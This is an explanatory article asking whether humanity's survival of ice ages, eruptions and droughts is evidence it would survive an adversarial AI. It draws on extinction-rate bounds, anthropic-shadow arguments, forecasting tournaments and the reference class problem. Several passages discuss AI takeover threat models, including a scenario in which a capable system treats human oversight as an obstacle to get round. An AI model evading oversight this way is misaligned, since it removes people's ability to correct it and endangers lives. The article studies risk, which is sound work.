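# What humanity's survival of natural catastrophes says about surviving intelligent adversaries

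## What is the argument from humanity's survival record?

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. For most of that time they had no agriculture or writing, yet they survived ice ages, long droughts and some very large volcanic eruptions. The argument from humanity's survival record is that a species with this history would probably also survive a catastrophe caused by an intelligent adversary, which in current debate usually means an advanced AI system. People use it to argue that AI will not kill everyone, even if it kills a great many people.

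The survival record is the length of time, and the list of disasters, through which humans have avoided extinction. The argument built on it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have survived every disaster so far.
2. They survived because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt.
3. Those traits would also defeat a threat that pursues a goal against them.
4. So such a threat is unlikely to drive humans extinct.

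Humans have survived so far, but it is less clear why. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, discussed this question with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humans may be resilient, in which case some of the protection carries over to new threats. Or the events that could have killed them, such as large asteroid impacts, may just be rare, in which case a long record of survival offers no reassurance about other threats.

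Large numbers and wide dispersal cannot explain humanity's whole survival record, because humans had neither for most of it. They lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the 200,000 years, Ord noted in the interview. Today's population is a thousand times its size for most of human history, according to a passage from Ord's book that appears in CuencaHighLife's *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history’s worst-case scenarios*. This partly helps the argument, since an eruption that failed to wipe out a small population on one continent should be even less likely to wipe out humanity now. But it also means the case for numbers and dispersal rests mostly on reasoning about the present world, and much less on the record.

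Humans plainly have some shared robustness, meaning features that protect against both natural disasters and enemies. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. How much of this protection would hold against an adversary working to defeat it is an open question.

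### Who makes the argument

The clearest example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-range political and economic events. They worked in teams, which wrote up the main reasons for their members' forecasts. For one question, participants estimated the probability that AI would drive humans extinct or leave fewer than 5,000 alive.

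Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, quotes one team on perhaps the most common argument against extinction, that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult". Another team made nearly the argument from humanity's survival record, citing human ingenuity, a history of adapting to massive change, and the spread of people into isolated and remote places. A third team counted two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the wider world.

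Some of the reasons in the same write-ups don't depend on the survival record. One team compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that an AI that attacked humanity would have no reason to exterminate either, since neither threatens it. This argument is about the AI's motives, and would be just as strong or weak if humans had existed for only a century.

The argument also appears outside the tournament. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, opens with the argument and then responds to it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes a study that began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out.

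The tournament's estimates roughly show how much the superforecasters relied on human toughness. For each cause, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and separately the chance of extinction. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a crude measure of how likely it is that a catastrophe would cause extinction.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
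|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Causes other than humans | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

These medians come from separate questions, so the last column doesn't show any individual's forecast, and part of the spread may come from differences in the typical size of each kind of catastrophe. Still, the superforecasters seem to have thought an AI catastrophe far more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction. They evidently thought that humanity's numbers and dispersal protect it better against some threats than others.

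The tournament's AI experts gave higher figures, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Both groups made their last updates by 31 October 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range number.

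### The opposing view

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), accepts humanity's survival record as evidence about natural hazards. Humans have outlasted these hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so an asteroid or an eruption is unlikely to end humanity in the next hundred, and studies of the individual hazards support this. But new technology brings "threats we have no track record of surviving", and Bostrom argues that the age of the species gives no strong grounds for confidence about those. Bostrom compares this to a cave that may or may not hold a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, a person who cannot tell has reason to treat it as unsafe.

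Ord reasons in a similar way. Someone who starts with a guess about how likely asteroids are to cause extinction should lower it on learning that humans have lasted 2,000 centuries without one doing so. Nothing comparable lowers the guess for dangers that humans create, so that guess depends on other evidence. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this does not show those dangers to be high. The objection removes a reason for reassurance, but anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone needs separate grounds for thinking so.

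Ord also allows that some resilience may carry over, so the two sides differ over how much protection is left when the threat is a capable AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the median forecast for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. One of the main sources of the gap was disagreement over whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

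The two groups also reasoned from different parts of history. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants were thinking of what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent species arrived.

### Threats that respond and threats that do not

A passive hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, is a source of harm that does not choose its target or change in response to defences. If a village survives an eruption by storing grain, the next one will not have changed in response, so storing grain is likely to work again against an eruption of the same size.

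Pathogens do change, because variants that get past people's immunity leave more copies of themselves. Over many generations, the disease evolves to evade this defence without any foresight. Natural selection is in this sense an optimizer, a process that searches possible actions or designs for those that score best on some goal.

The danger a pathogen poses depends greatly on the goal it is shaped to serve. As Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues, natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and it favours killing the host only when that helps them spread. A person trying to kill everyone would design a pathogen to do that. Ord put the chance of extinction over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. According to Hadshar, the tournament's forecasters also thought engineered pathogens were more dangerous, but only by a factor of five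 or six, and they gave much lower figures for both.

Predators evolve too, but they also learn within their lifetimes. A fox that fails at the henhouse door can try the roof the same night. Human enemies can also plan, so they can respond to a defence before it is first tested, by studying a wall in advance, bribing a guard, or waiting for winter. Threats respond sooner as we move from volcanoes to human planners, so a defence's past success becomes weaker evidence that it will succeed again.

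An adaptive adversary is an opponent whose success is the defender's loss and who changes its behaviour in response to the defence. It need not be malicious. A chess program, for example, is an adaptive adversary within the game. Some tournament teams argued that AI systems would not have ill intent, but that does not address most of the worry. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's scenario, a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle to get round, then alters the environment on a large scale, and people die because their survival plays no part in its goals.

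But a system that is indifferent to humans has little reason to hunt down villagers who pose no threat to it, as the tournament teams said. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that side effects would reach the villagers anyway. An AI with uncontested control of the world might cover the land with factories and power plants, or heat the surface beyond what people can stand. For someone in the Sahara, this would be much like a passive hazard, since nothing would be targeting them, but on a scale that no human population has lived through.

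That reply assumes a system that has already won and cares about nothing human. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources available to such a system, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could be enough. But if a month's delay would lose the system much more than a millionth of what it values, a weak preference would not stop its industrial expansion from killing a large share of humanity.

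### What "survive" can mean

"Survive" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the species avoids extinction, the death of every member. (The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors is slightly looser.) It can also mean that societies avoid collapse, so that people keep the states, trade and technology they depend on. Or it can mean that humans keep control over their own future, which they could lose while remaining alive in large numbers.

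The survival record is direct evidence only about extinction, and only from the kinds of hazard that earlier humans faced. It is much less reassuring about collapse. According to figures that Wiblin and colleagues take from Ord's book, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and European diseases may have killed as much as 90% of the population of the Americas. Humanity survived both, so its survival is a poor guide to what happens to any particular society. ÓhÉigeartaigh also relays risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that an extinction rate estimated from the distant past leaves out how the old hazards would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

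Some collapses would be nearly as final as extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable if the human population stayed below one million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Bostrom considers a collapse without recovery an existential catastrophe, a category that includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

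The record contains no cases of loss of control, because no other kind of agent has ever taken control of the future from humans. Ord illustrates the condition with blackbirds and orangutans, which are alive but do not decide what becomes of them. His 10% estimate of the risk from AI is for this outcome. It multiplies a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction, which is a different event, though people sometimes compare the two figures.

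Much of the disagreement about AI shrinks when people consider more than extinction this century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to cause a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. These outcomes included a halving of the human population and very low levels of well-being. Humanity could suffer either and still have survived in the sense its record covers.

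## What does the record show about natural hazards?

Humans have never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to show how often it happens. Adding up the estimated chance that each known natural hazard kills everybody might leave some hazards out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses the length of humanity's survival, which covers every natural hazard, including any that nobody has thought of. This gives an upper bound that the risk is unlikely to exceed, though the risk could be far lower.

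### Deriving the bound

Suppose the chance of extinction is the same small number, μ, every year. The chance of surviving t years is then very close to e^(−μt). A constant rate is a simplification, but it fits the fossil histories of many groups of species fairly well. If the rate has varied, the same calculation bounds its average.

The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia date from about 195,000 years ago, which rounds to 200,000. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about two in a billion. At 1 in a million a year, it would be 82%. Humanity's survival therefore fits the lower rate far better.

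Snyder-Beattie and colleagues express this as a relative likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record under one extinction rate divided by its probability under a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year. Humanity would almost certainly survive 200,000 years at that very low rate, so the relative likelihood of any other rate is practically equal to e^(−μt). For a relative likelihood of one in a million, e^(−μt) is 0.000001 and μt is about 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 years gives a rate of roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. For a relative likelihood of one in ten, μt is about 2.3 and the rate is 1 in 87,000 a year.

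Longer records give tighter bounds:

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate with relative likelihood of one in ten | Annual rate with relative likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
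| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The chance that the rate is that high depends on both its relative likelihood and how plausible each rate seemed before anyone looked at the record, so a relative likelihood of one in ten does not mean a 10% chance. The survival of the genus *Homo*, in the last row, is weaker evidence about *Homo sapiens* than its length suggests, because the genus has often contained several species at once and could outlive a disaster that wiped out one of them.

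A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.1% over a century. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than humans at 0.0043%, which is lower than any of these bounds. The strictest bound comes to about 0.009% over the same period.

### The anthropic shadow

This method may be biased by an observation selection effect. Only a species that has survived can count the years of its survival, so perhaps any species that does the counting will find a long record, however dangerous its past.

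*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a very large volcanic eruption to show how survival biases the record. Suppose the eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such planets, fifty would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other fifty would have an eruption, and people would survive on five. People would then be alive to study the past on 55 planets, but would find an eruption on only five of those, or 9%. If they took 9% as the true chance, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier.

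The "anthropic shadow" is the set of catastrophes that people cannot find in their own past because nobody would have survived them. For example, no one will discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across hit the Earth within the last million years. The shadow biases estimates of how often hazards occur, and the bias is worst when scientists rely mainly on traces on Earth. A telescope survey of asteroids avoids much of this bias because the number of asteroids now in the sky does not depend on which impacts humans lived through.

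Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how badly this could distort their bound. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further threshold, such as language, writing or science, before anyone could examine the record. They modelled the wait for this threshold in four ways:

- a single chance event, equally likely in every year
- a single chance event that becomes more likely over time, for instance because populations grow
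- a series of chance events that must happen in order
- a fixed period that never varies.

With a single event that is equally likely at any time, the bound barely changes. Even if the event would normally take billions of years, the one-in-ten bound loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the one-in-a-million bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because species that survive by luck tend to produce scientists early. If species like ours usually died out within 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, and those scientists would find far less than 200,000 years of history behind them. The same is true when the event becomes gradually more likely, or when there are only a few steps. With two steps, the typical survivor would find a record of about 2,000 years.

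A fixed wait removes this protection, because scientists cannot appear early. If they always take 195,000 years to appear, they will all find a record of at least 195,000 years of survival, whatever the risk was. Only the remaining 5,000 years would count as evidence, and the one-in-ten bound would weaken to about 1 in 2,200 a year. A long series of steps has nearly the same effect, because the delays average out and the total wait is nearly fixed.

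Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed or nearly fixed wait is implausible. In their 16-step version, the chance of scientists appearing within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion, which seems far too low. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of such changes can vary by more than 100,000 years. This is good evidence about art and tools but weaker evidence about science, since no society had writing until a little over 5,000 years ago.

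### Does the bound need correcting at all?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the whole correction is a mistake, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even when they could not easily have had different evidence.

Thomas compares the eruptions to coin flips. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, while a nearby dog that sometimes barks at heads stays quiet. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, the dog's silence would be some evidence of few heads. But he has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more from the silence. Similarly, once geologists have counted the eruptions, the fact that none killed everyone is no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

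The factor of 5.5 is correct for survivors who already know the true chance of an eruption and want to know how few eruptions to expect in their past. Survivors who are trying to estimate the true chance should also take into account that they are alive. Suppose they look back over twenty periods of a million years each and find eruptions in about 9% of them. Their chance of surviving all twenty periods would be about 18% if the true chance of an eruption were 9%, but only about six in a million if it were 50%. Their survival is therefore evidence for the lower figure, and Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the bias.

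Thomas makes the same objection to the four models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that humans produced scientists before dying out, and asked what further evidence the 200,000 years provided. But reaching that point is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes it, the likelihood of every rate changes by the same factor, which cancels when the rates are compared. The original bound then holds even if the time humans took to produce scientists was fixed. A Martian historian, whose existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes, would count humanity's 200,000 years of survival as evidence without adjusting for it, and Thomas sees no reason for humans to do otherwise.

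This assumes that people can reason about chances in the usual way even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Thomas expects some philosophers to reject this assumption, but to reject the bound, they would also have to believe that science takes an almost fixed time to appear.

### Other species and known hazards

Looking at other mammals also avoids the selection effect, since the extinction of most of them would not have stopped humans from evolving. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year. Humans' numbers, range and varied diet may make them safer than a typical mammal.

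The evidence from hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) is similar. The median species lasts about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. These lifespans imply extinction rates well below a bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, though some of the rates are too high to confirm the strictest bound of 1 in 870,000. Some hominins probably died out because of *Homo sapiens*, so the natural extinction rate may have been lower.

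The known hazards are also rare enough to be consistent with humanity's survival so far. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that researchers have linked to mass extinctions, happen about once every 32 million years. Estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres differ widely. One puts them at every 1.1 million years, and a more recent one at every 17,000. If the more recent estimate is right, modern humans have lived through about a dozen, so a typical one cannot be very likely to kill everyone.

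These frequencies help answer Ord's question of whether humans are resilient or the worst events are just rare. The chance that a flood basalt began in the last 200,000 years is less than 1%, and the chance that an asteroid of 5 kilometres or more struck is about 3%. *Homo sapiens* has probably never faced either, so its survival is almost no evidence that people could live through one. Its survival is better evidence of resilience to large eruptions, droughts and ice ages, which humans did face.

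### Toba and the Campanian eruption

The most severe eruption of the past two million years took place about 74,000 years ago at Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity, because they see signs of a population crash at about the same time.

The evidence that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reviewed in 2019 mostly suggests that the Toba eruption did not cause a human population crash. Some climate records show no severe volcanic winter in Africa, where most humans then lived. Archaeological sites in South Africa show that people there thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes also seem to have escaped a crash, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. However, the climate records average conditions over decades, so they could miss a few terrible years, and the archaeology does not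 rule out a brief disaster followed by a quick recovery.

If Toba's effects in Africa were mild, the eruption tested human toughness less than its size suggests. People there survived partly because they lived thousands of kilometres from the volcano.

The later Campanian Ignimbrite eruption in Italy, which severely affected the climate of the northern hemisphere about 39,000 years ago, may have been worse for the people closer to it. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* describes a woman from what is now Czechia whose population shows no genetic continuity with people who lived after about 40,000 years ago. The paper suggests a possible link with the eruption, but this is unproven.

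### A near-extinction 900,000 years ago?

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that human ancestors once fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals. They estimate that the population stayed that small for 117,000 years, from about 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. This was long before *Homo sapiens*, but within the two-million-year record of the genus.

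The FitCoal method starts by counting how many genetic variants appear in only one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. Past population sizes affect these counts, so the method searches for a population history that would have produced them.

Other geneticists doubted the result from the start. One told the Taipei Times (2023) that scepticism among population geneticists was "pretty much unanimous". The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* notes that human fossils of about this age come from several parts of the world, which suggests that any crash was limited.

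The method can mislead because quite different histories can produce almost the same tally. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with a mild decline and no severe bottleneck, whose tally closely matched the one predicted by Hu and colleagues' history. When they ran FitCoal on it, the program wrongly reported a sharp bottleneck, while two other methods recovered roughly the right history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also found that a model with the bottleneck fits the genetic data worse than one without it.

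Members of the original team defended their result in July 2026. *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues used to construct their alternative history, and checked both against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was off by a factor of about 100. FitCoal also detected a bottleneck in simulated data that contained one, and mushi did not. This result favours FitCoal, but a method can pass that test and still report bottlenecks that never happened, which was Deng and colleagues' main complaint.

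The signal may also come from a population that split and later rejoined, which can look in the genetic data like one that shrank and grew. Most of these models don't allow for this, because they treat human ancestors as one population that mixed freely. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) found that the data fit better if two groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. Their model also has a strong bottleneck, but in only one of the groups and soon after the split, hundreds of thousands of years before the one Hu and colleagues reported.

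The argument from humanity's survival record should not rely on this episode as evidence of either resilience or fragility. If it happened, it is impressive that a very small population lasted for more than 100,000 years, but the lineage also came close to ending.

### Do people get better at surviving disasters?

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) looked at whether earlier disturbances helped populations withstand later ones. They collected radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in 16 regions, covering 30,000 years, and used the number of dates from each period as a rough estimate of population. They found 154 downturns, periods when the estimate fell well below the level expected from population growth. Half lasted about a century or more, and in about a third the estimate fell by more than half.

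Riris and colleagues measured how far the population fell in each downturn and how much of the loss it had recovered by the end. Populations with more frequent downturns fell less and recovered more. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, and the researchers suggest that this repeated exposure made them more resilient. They speculate that survivors learned more about their land, built better infrastructure or strengthened their ties with neighbours.

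The study's measure of frequency may be flawed. For each downturn, it divides the number of downturns the region had experienced so far by the length of the current one, so a short downturn gets a higher frequency than a long one at the same point in a region's history. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, some of the correlation would appear even if nobody had learned anything. The study also left out regions with no reported downturns, and 65 of the 154 downturns have no clear cause.

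Even if the finding is right, it depends on disasters that were regional and left survivors who could pass on what they had learned. A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. The regional disasters were also spread out over a long time. South Africa's Cape region had 17 downturns in about 10,000 years, and the Korean Peninsula had three in 4,000. A lesson from one drought could help in the next because droughts resemble each other.

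Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014), in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, found a similar pattern in forests, which regrew faster where past disturbances had been more frequent. But they warned that the damage people now do to forests is mostly very different from past natural disturbances.

### Which risks the bound covers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Modern life has made some natural hazards worse. Travel can now spread a disease that would once have stayed in one place, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

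The bound is still of some use for hazards like these, because it shows how much more dangerous they must have become for a given estimate of today's risk to be right. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for earlier humans, or 870 times on the strictest bound. Nuclear weapons have no natural baseline for this comparison, because they did not exist before 1945.

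## When does surviving one kind of threat count as evidence about another?

Humanity's survival record can be evidence about a threat if humans have already been exposed to that threat for some time. If they haven't, the record can still be evidence, provided that whatever let humans survive droughts and eruptions would also let them survive the new threat. The two calculations below illustrate these conditions with round numbers, which are not estimates of any real risk.

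### Years of exposure

Suppose natural hazards would drive humans extinct at an average rate of μₙ a year, and adversaries at a rate of μₐ. If humans have faced natural hazards for tₙ years and adversaries for tₐ years, their chance of surviving both is

e^(−μₙtₙ − μₐtₐ)

A threat's extinction rate applies only to the years in which humanity was exposed to that threat. At a relative likelihood of one in ten, the 200,000 years that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used give an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year on the natural extinction rate. For a new threat with only five years of exposure, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.46 a year, equivalent to a 37% chance of extinction each year.

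Five years of survival are therefore evidence against only the most extreme rates. A threat with a rate of 0.01 a year would probably end humanity within a century, yet humans would have a 95% chance of surviving the first five years. Humanity would have to survive for about 2,200 years to bring the same bound below a 10% risk per century.

With no exposure, tₐ is zero and the second term disappears. Every value of μₐ, including zero, then fits the record equally well, so the record is not evidence that μₐ is high or low.

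Even the five years may overstate our exposure, because time spent alongside AI systems too weak to kill everyone is not exposure to a system that could. Similarly, someone who has lived safely with a tiger cub for a year has had no exposure to a grown tiger.

### Which threats belong together?

This calculation requires first deciding which threats are of the same kind. If AI is the same kind of danger as those humans have already survived, the record covers 200,000 years and the bound is very reassuring, but if AI is a new kind, the record covers at most a few years.

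The probability of an event can change with the class a person puts it in, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Many see it as a defect of the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rival theories, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. A forecaster who calls their estimate of AI risk a personal judgement still has to decide which past cases should inform it.

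According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem of choosing which cases to group together, but these tools cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer can test whether its way of grouping drivers predicts accidents well overall. We can't test a way of grouping threats to humanity like this because we have no set of human extinctions to compare it with.

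Risk estimates vary enormously with the choice of reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) collects classes that might include the arrival of superhuman AI and uses them to form starting estimates of the risk over fifty years.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
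| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes extinction, given that none has | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The average in the last row is more than a thousand times the average in the first. The row on inventions uses the exposure calculation but counts inventions instead of years. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, the estimate for the next invention after n harmless ones is 0.5/(n + 1), or about 6% after seven and 0.6% after eighty. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, because there have been no extinctions so far. The averages are also sensitive to method. Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one cuts the last row's figure from 6.7% to 0.5%.

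Critics call comparing reference classes in this way "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. People who start from what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI than people who start from asteroids.

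Bird extinctions show how badly a forecast based on one kind of threat can fail for another. Since 1500, natural catastrophes have wiped out no known bird species and only one subspecies, the San Benedicto rock wren, which died out in a volcanic eruption, according to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*. Humans caused most of the losses over the same period, directly or through the animals they brought with them. Five centuries is too short to sample the rarest natural disasters, but a forecaster in 1500 who relied on birds' survival of eruptions and storms would have missed nearly all the extinctions that followed.

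### Robustness that carries over

The survival record could be useful even without any exposure, if it shows that humans are hard to kill. Suppose humanity is either robust or fragile, with even odds. Suppose also that a record like the actual one is 95% likely for a robust species and 5% likely for a fragile one. Given the record, the probability that humanity is robust is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

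How far this improves the odds against an adversary depends on how much robustness matters against that adversary:

| Adversary | Chance of survival if robust | Chance of survival if fragile | Estimate before the record | Estimate after the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Strong | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Weak | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.9895 |

The estimated chance of surviving an adversary rises by the increase in the probability that humanity is robust, here 0.45, multiplied by the difference between the chance of survival if humanity is robust and the chance if it is not. For the moderate adversary that difference is 0.8, so the estimate rises by 0.36. For the strong adversary it is 0.1, so the estimate rises by only 0.045. A longer record of past disasters would hardly change the estimate for the strong adversary, because even certainty that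 humanity is robust would raise it no higher than 0.15.

Humanity's record of surviving natural catastrophes also adds little evidence about whether we would survive a weak adversary, since our chances there are excellent anyway. The record is therefore most informative about adversaries of middling strength. People who agree on all the facts of prehistory can still disagree about their value as evidence because they expect AI systems of different strength.

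The 5% figure for a fragile species may also be too low, since the worst events may just be rare, as Ord noted. If a fragile species had an 80% chance of producing the same survival record, the probability of robustness would rise only to 54%, and the estimate for the moderate adversary only from 0.50 to 0.53. *Homo sapiens* has probably never faced the largest natural hazards, so this possibility deserves considerable weight.

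### A parallel from physics

Philosophers of physics have studied an inference with the same structure. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint radiation, which nobody has detected. But physicists can build "dumb holes", fluids that flow inward faster than sound travels, so that sound cannot escape. The equations for the two systems have the same form. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) prove in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* that finding the radiation's counterpart in a fluid can raise the probability that black holes radiate, if some common assumption makes both more likely.

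They also find that the support levels off. Experiments on more kinds of fluid keep adding support, but under plausible starting assumptions they never make the black hole result certain, just as more survived eruptions cannot raise the estimate above 0.15. An experiment is also less informative about black holes when physicists are already confident about how the fluid works. Similarly, we learn little about how tough people are when they survive a mild drought, because anyone would have expected them to survive it.

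*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) rejects the inference from fluids to black holes as circular. The inference assumes that the two are alike in the relevant respect, which is the point in doubt, and no number of experiments on fluids can establish it. The same objection applies to the calculation about robustness, which assumes that a single quality protects people from both eruptions and enemies. Humanity's record of surviving natural hazards would look the same whether or not that assumption were true.

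The objection succeeds against anyone who relies on the survival record alone. Dardashti and colleagues say that their analysis shows that the inference is consistent but does not by itself validate it. People can have other grounds for the common assumption, but for survival these have to come from studying how population size, dispersal and other traits keep people alive.

### Comparing how the protection works

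In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel examines when a causal claim established in one population holds in another that researchers cannot study directly. The easiest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that the claim carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least. Arguing that humans will survive the next threat because they have survived everything so far has the same weakness if the speaker knows little about that threat.

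Demanding proof that the two cases are alike creates another problem, called the extrapolator's circle. Anyone who knew enough about the second case to be sure it resembled the first would no longer need the first as evidence. If engineers knew exactly how an AI system would attack and could show that dispersal would defeat the attack, they could ignore the history of eruptions.

Steel proposes comparing the two mechanisms only where they are most likely to differ. His main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Deliberately exposing people to them would be unethical, and Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that many exposed people who developed liver cancer also had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process the poisons. The early steps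 were similar, but at a later step mice detoxified the poisons very effectively while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to the effect in humans. Steel recommends looking especially at late stages that any effect must pass through.

Whatever its cause, human extinction ends with the last scattered groups dying or no longer having children. Natural hazards tend to weaken before they get that far. Ash thins with distance, and an epidemic can run out of people to infect. An adversary that wanted everyone dead could concentrate its effort on those last groups. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel uses "disrupting factor" for something that cancels a cause's usual effect. The ability to find and reach isolated people would be a disrupting factor for the protection that isolation normally gives.

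Russo also objects that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of outcomes. This is a problem for the survival record, since either toughness or luck could have produced it.

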